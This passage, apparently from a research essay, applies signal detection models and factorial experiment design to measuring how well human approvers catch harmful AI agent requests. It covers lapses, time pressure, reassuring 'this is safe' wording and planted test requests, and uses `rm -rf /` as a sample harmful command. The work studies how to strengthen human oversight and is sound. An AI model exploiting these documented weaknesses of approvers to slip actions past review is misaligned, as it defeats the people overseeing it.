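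In the first study, 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model. Their final accuracy was 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the AI's direct answers. Half of them first read arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the AI got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, and each person had only one such question.

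The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. For each of 48 questions, they gave their initial view, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. Half of the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4, and scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged only about 40% of those points likely to help. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also scored 73%.

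Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. That is plausible, but some of the growth could be reasonable. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms those has a reason to trust the rest a little more. Participants also moved less toward wrong answers than toward right ones. A firmer test would randomly assign some people to research the same questions without seeing the AI's answer. Ten participants did work without it, but they were too few and were not part of the random assignment.

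An approver who sees "no risk found" above a command could make the same mistake by opening the script, confirming that most of its lines are ordinary, and stopping there. Asking for her judgement before showing her the verdict might make this less likely. That would be consistent with the earlier baggage experiment, in which advice offset time pressure only when it came after people had inspected the image. But asking first would lose most of the time that an advisory check saves, so it makes sense mainly for the few requests where a miss would do serious damage.

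## How can the effects be separated in one experiment?

An approver at work deals with rare harm, long sessions, deadlines and reassuring wording all at once, but most of the studies so far varied only one of these at a time. A single experiment can vary several together and estimate each one's effect on d′ and c if the analysis expresses the signal detection model as a regression.

### The model as a regression

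Code every harmful request as h = +½ and every harmless one as h = −½. The whole model is then one line:

z(P(deny)) = −c + d′h

P(deny) is the probability that the approver denies the request. The right-hand side is −c + d′/2 for a harmful request and −c − d′/2 for a harmless one. These are the same expressions for z(H) and z(F) that gave the formulas for d′ and c. Statisticians call a regression on the z scale a probit regression. DeCarlo described its link with signal detection theory in 1998, and *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (Vuorre, 2017) shows how to fit the model with standard software. For one person who gave 300 answers in the tutorial's memory experiment, calculation by hand gives a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.06. The regression gives a slope (d′) of 1.38 and an intercept (−c) of +0.06.

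The intercept is −c, so a positive correlation between the intercept and slope means a negative correlation between the criterion and d′. In the tutorial's analysis of all 48 people, the intercept and slope have a correlation of 0.20, which Vuorre misreads as a positive correlation between the criterion and d′. The interval for the 0.20 estimate runs from −0.11 to 0.48, so there may be no correlation.

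Now add a time limit, T, coded +½ for the short limit and −½ for the long one:

z(P(deny)) = −c + d′h + aT + sTh

Going from the long time limit to the short one changes the criterion c by −a and the sensitivity d′ by s. The main effect of time is therefore the criterion shift, and its interaction with h is the change in sensitivity. The main effects of base rate and wording, and their interactions with h, can be interpreted in the same way.

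The ±½ coding matters because if harmful requests are coded as 1 and harmless ones as 0, the time coefficient measures only the change in z(F), not the criterion shift. In the discussion of time pressure, halving the time of the approver with a fixed lean toward approval lowered her hit rate from 60% to 38% and left her false alarm rate at about 6%. With ±½ coding, a is −0.27 and s is −0.53, so c rose and d′ fell. With 0/1 coding, the model fits equally well but the time coefficient is about zero, so an analyst who reads it as the criterion shift will wrongly report that there was none.

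The regression describes what changed, not why, so it can't tell habit from a sensible reluctance to interrupt urgent work.

### Differences between approvers and between requests

Approvers differ in how cautious and how skilled they are, and some requests look more dangerous than others of the same kind. The model can include both:

z(P(deny)) = −(c + uᵢ) + (d′ + vᵢ)h + wⱼ

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the amounts by which person i's criterion and sensitivity differ from the average, and wⱼ is how much more dangerous request j looks than a typical request of its kind. The software estimates how much each varies.

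Leaving them out distorts d′, as pooling the answers of the invented approvers Ines and Tom did. Suppose people's criteria have a standard deviation of 0.5 and requests have one of 0.6. The second figure is roughly what Yan's seven overreach actions show in the per-action group, after an allowance for chance, though the call to the airport accounts for much of it. If everyone has the same sensitivity, pooling all the answers divides both d′ and c by

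√(1 + 0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.27

so a d′ of 2.0 comes out as about 1.6. Pratte and Rouder (2011) object to such pooling in studies of recognition memory, where researchers almost always averaged over people, items or both. Averaging would be justified if these did not differ, but they differ substantially.

Ignoring the differences between requests also makes the results look too certain. *Type-1 error inflation in the traditional by-participant analysis to metamemory accuracy* (Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues, 2014) examines this problem in studies of how well people predict what they will remember. These studies usually calculate a score for each person and then test the average. Any set of items will have some accidental pattern, and everyone who sees those items will tend to show it, so recruiting more people only makes the pattern more statistically significant. In the paper's simulations,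 tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time sometimes did so about 30% of the time.

For approval prompts, this affects some comparisons more than others. If every action appears with every wording, an unusually alarming action raises denials under all of them, so the wordings can still be compared. The comparison can still mislead if reassuring wording works better for payments than for deletions, so the model should let the effect of wording vary from request to request. d′ is affected more, because harmful and harmless requests are necessarily different items. *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli* gives an example in which 26 people responded to one set of items about bugs and another about fruit. Letting the two sets vary by different amounts raised the standard error of the difference between them from 0.31 to 0.37.

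The model also improves the individual estimates by pulling each person's values toward the group average, most strongly for extreme scores. A person with no false alarms therefore gets a usable d′ without a correction to the counts.

### Adding a lapse rate

Let λ be the share of prompts that an approver answers without examining them, and g the share of those that she denies anyway. Then

P(deny) = λg + (1 − λ)Φ(−c + d′h)

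where Φ reverses z and turns a distance back into a probability. (The terms for people and requests go inside the brackets.) The model now has four unknowns, but a record of approvals and denials gives only a hit rate and a false alarm rate. As Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, point out, two numbers can't determine four.

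They addressed this by varying the strength of the evidence, as earlier vigilance studies did to separate lapses from a higher threshold. Participants saw four three-digit readings at a time and judged whether they came from the source that counted as a signal. Errors on extreme readings were treated as evidence of guessing, because an attentive person rarely misjudges those readings. Between the first and last four minutes, lapses became more common and people guessed "signal" less often, but their estimates of the average also became less noisy. These changes partly cancelled out, so the raw response rates moved very little, and an analysis of hit rates alone would have missed most of the changes.

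For approvers, plainly harmful requests can serve as the extreme readings. If everyone who reads these requests would deny them, the share approved is λ(1 − g). The share of plainly harmless requests that people deny is λg. If people approve 15% of the harmful requests and deny 1% of the harmless ones, λ is 16% and g is about 6%. Researchers should first check that unhurried readers deny practically all the "plainly harmful" requests, since otherwise λ will include cases where people read the request but didn't recognize the harm. These requests also need to be as long as the others, because someone who reads none of the 40-line scripts can still catch `rm -rf /` at a glance.

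Response times give a second, partial measure of lapses. People read ordinary prose at about four words a second, so an answer after one second to a 40-word prompt is almost certainly a lapse. The cut-off should depend on the prompt's length, and the researchers should fix it before they see the data. It will miss anyone who spends longer than that on the prompt without paying attention.

The third source is a log of what the approver opened. In Yan's interface, technical tool names appeared only if the participant clicked a "more-info" icon. An experimenter could put the decisive evidence behind such an icon and record the clicks. An approver who never clicked the icon can't have used that evidence, though she may have read everything else. Comparing d′ between people who clicked and people who didn't would be a mistake, because people who are already suspicious are more likely to click.

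### A factorial design

A factorial experiment combines every level of each factor with every level of the others. Two time limits (5 and 20 seconds per prompt), two base rates (10% and 40%) and three kinds of wording give 12 combinations. The wording is a neutral description, the same description followed by "this is safe", or the description with one relevant fact added, such as the address a script sends its output to. Harmless requests get an equally relevant fact, so people can't tell whether a request is harmful just from the presence of an added fact.

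Each person answers 240 prompts:

| | 10% group | 40% group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, of ordinary difficulty | 18 | 18 |
| Plainly harmful | 6 | 6 |
| Harmless | 144 | 144 |
| Fillers | 72 harmless | 72 harmful |

The fillers set the base rate. The analysis leaves them out and compares answers only on the 168 requests that both groups see, so a difference between the groups can't come from different actions. Base rate varies between people, because someone who has just seen a stream with 40% harmful requests would expect a similar rate in the next one. The researchers tell each group its base rate and give no feedback. Time limit varies within each person, in two blocks of 120 requests, and half of the people start with the short limit so that drift over the session isn't mistaken for an effect of the time limit. Wording varies from prompt to prompt. No one sees the same action twice, and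 across people each action appears equally often with each wording. If time runs out, the software records "no answer" rather than an approval.

The requests must also be hard enough that reviewers both miss some harmful ones and raise some false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' study, each step up in the detail of the trace multiplied the odds of a false alarm by 1.44. No single item drove this result, since the figure stayed between 1.40 and 1.49 when any one item was left out. But hit rates were near 100%, which left almost no room to see d′ change. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that many tasks in monitoring research produce too few false alarms for reliable estimates. Some of the harmless requests should therefore look alarming, and pilot tests should aim for hit rates of about 40% to 80%.

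The table uses invented figures to show what a short time limit might do. The first row shows the long limit, and each other row shows one kind of change that lowers the hit rate to 40%. In this example, people always approve when they lapse. The last two columns come from the simple formulas, which ignore lapses.

| | Ordinary harmful denied | Harmless denied | Plainly harmful denied | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
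| Long limit | 60% | 6% | 100% | 0.66 | 1.8 |
| Short limit, pure bias effect | 40% | 2% | 100% | 1.16 | 1.8 |
| Short limit, pure sensitivity effect | 40% | 14% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.8 |
| Short limit, lapses on a third of prompts | 40% | 4% | 67% | 1.01 | 1.5 |

In the regression, the second row is a main effect of time (a = −0.5) with no interaction, and the third is an interaction (s = −1.0) with no main effect. But in percentages, the pure bias effect looks like an interaction, because it lowers hits by 20 points and false alarms by only four. The lapses seem to change both c and d′, although the people who read the prompts judged them exactly as before. Only the column for plainly harmful requests distinguishes the lapses from a real change in c and d′.

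The same model can test combinations of effects. A three-way interaction between time, wording and h would show whether the wording "this is safe" reduces sensitivity more when people are in a hurry.

### How many harmful prompts are enough?

The standard error of z(H), which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value, is approximately

√[H(1 − H)/n] / φ(z(H))

where n is the number of harmful prompts and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For a hit rate of 60% on 20 prompts this is 0.110/0.386, or 0.28, and the 95% interval is ±0.56. The approver's true hit rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 79%.

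At a base rate of 1%, she would have to answer 2,000 prompts to see those 20 harmful ones. At eight seconds each, that takes nearly four and a half hours. If her false alarm rate is 6%, the other 1,980 prompts would be enough to estimate z(F) to within 0.09, so nearly all the uncertainty in d′ comes from the 20 harmful ones.

c is the easier quantity to measure, because its formula halves the sum of the two z-values and so halves the error. Suppose an experiment collects 40 harmful answers in each of two conditions, with hit rates near 60%. If both c and d′ really change by 0.5, the experiment has a 94% chance of detecting the change in c and only a 42% chance of detecting the change in d′. (This ignores differences between people and requests, which make both chances smaller.) A small study will therefore often find a shifted criterion and "no effect on sensitivity" even when the two moved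 equally. Detecting the change in d′ 80% of the time takes about 100 harmful answers per condition.

One way to get enough answers to harmful prompts is to pool across people. Fifty people who each answer 200 prompts, two of them harmful, supply 100 answers to harmful prompts at a true base rate of 1%, and each person needs less than half an hour. *Assessing cognitive dysfunction in Parkinson's disease* did this with an online test, where long sessions were not feasible. It used a model with individual differences to get sound group estimates from many people with few trials each. Such data provide little information about any one person. Adding people also can't make up for a shortage of distinct requests. If requests vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 and everyone sees the same 18 harmful ones, z(H) for harmful requests in general stays uncertain by ±0.28 even with a million participants.

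Confidence ratings make each answer only somewhat more informative. Even if people could report the exact strength of every impression, the average over 20 harmful prompts would still be uncertain by 1.96/√20, or ±0.44, compared with ±0.56 without ratings. Ratings help more when the hit rate is close to 0 or 100%. They are mainly useful here for checking whether the two curves are equally wide, because if they aren't, a pure criterion shift can produce an interaction with h. Asking for ratings may also change behaviour, since people have to look at a request to rate its danger. Collecting ratings from a randomly chosen subset of people would show whether this happens.

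Planted items supply harmful prompts with known labels, which records of ordinary work lack. But planting 20 in 400 prompts raises the base rate to 5%, so the measured c applies to approvers who see harm that often. d′ should transfer to rarer harm better than c does. Spreading a few planted prompts over many people is the least disruptive of these options and the best for estimating c under real conditions.

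### Threats to validity

Participants who expect a test look for traps, and even those who don't expect one will be on guard after the first `rm -rf /`. The plainly harmful requests used to identify lapses may therefore prevent further lapses for a while. Researchers can place these requests at random, include the number of prompts since the last one as a predictor, and analyse each person's response to the first one separately. It would also help to give participants real work that the prompts interrupt, and to ask them afterwards what they thought the study was about.

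Most experiments have no real stakes. Yan's participants received $10 each, and nothing they approved could affect their own money or messages. An experimenter can pay for hits and charge for false alarms, which makes it possible to calculate the best threshold, but losing a few cents is far less serious than leaking a customer database. Low stakes probably distort c and the lapse rate more than they distort what an attentive reader can detect. If so, d′ measured in a laboratory is a better guide to real work than c measured there.

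Each decision can also affect the next. An approver who has just denied something may be more alert, or may be reluctant to deny again. The regression can include her previous answer and its interaction with h. Lapses are harder to handle. Someone who has stopped reading usually stays that way for several prompts, but the model of Gyles and colleagues treats each lapse as independent. Treating a run of 30 unread prompts as 30 independent events would make the estimated lapse rate look far more precise than it is. A model in which people switch between reading and not reading, and tend to stay in each state, would fit better.

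### Planted requests at work

A trial with employees doing their normal tasks would be much less artificial, but it involves deceiving people who did not sign up for an experiment. Approving a planted request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's trial, and denying one should not make the person spend an hour investigating. Once employees know about the tests, they may also dismiss a real attack as another test.

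An organisation can ask for general consent in advance ("some prompts over the next six months will be tests"), though this will make people more suspicious for a time. Someone independent should review the plan. Yan's study had no formal ethics review because no review board was available, which is easier to defend for a simulation with consenting participants than for hidden tests on staff.

The results should not reach an employee's manager. A person who catches 12 of 20 planted requests in a year could have a long-run catch rate as low as 38% or as high as 79%. Ranking approvers on such scores would mostly reward luck and give them all a reason to deny any request that looks like a test.
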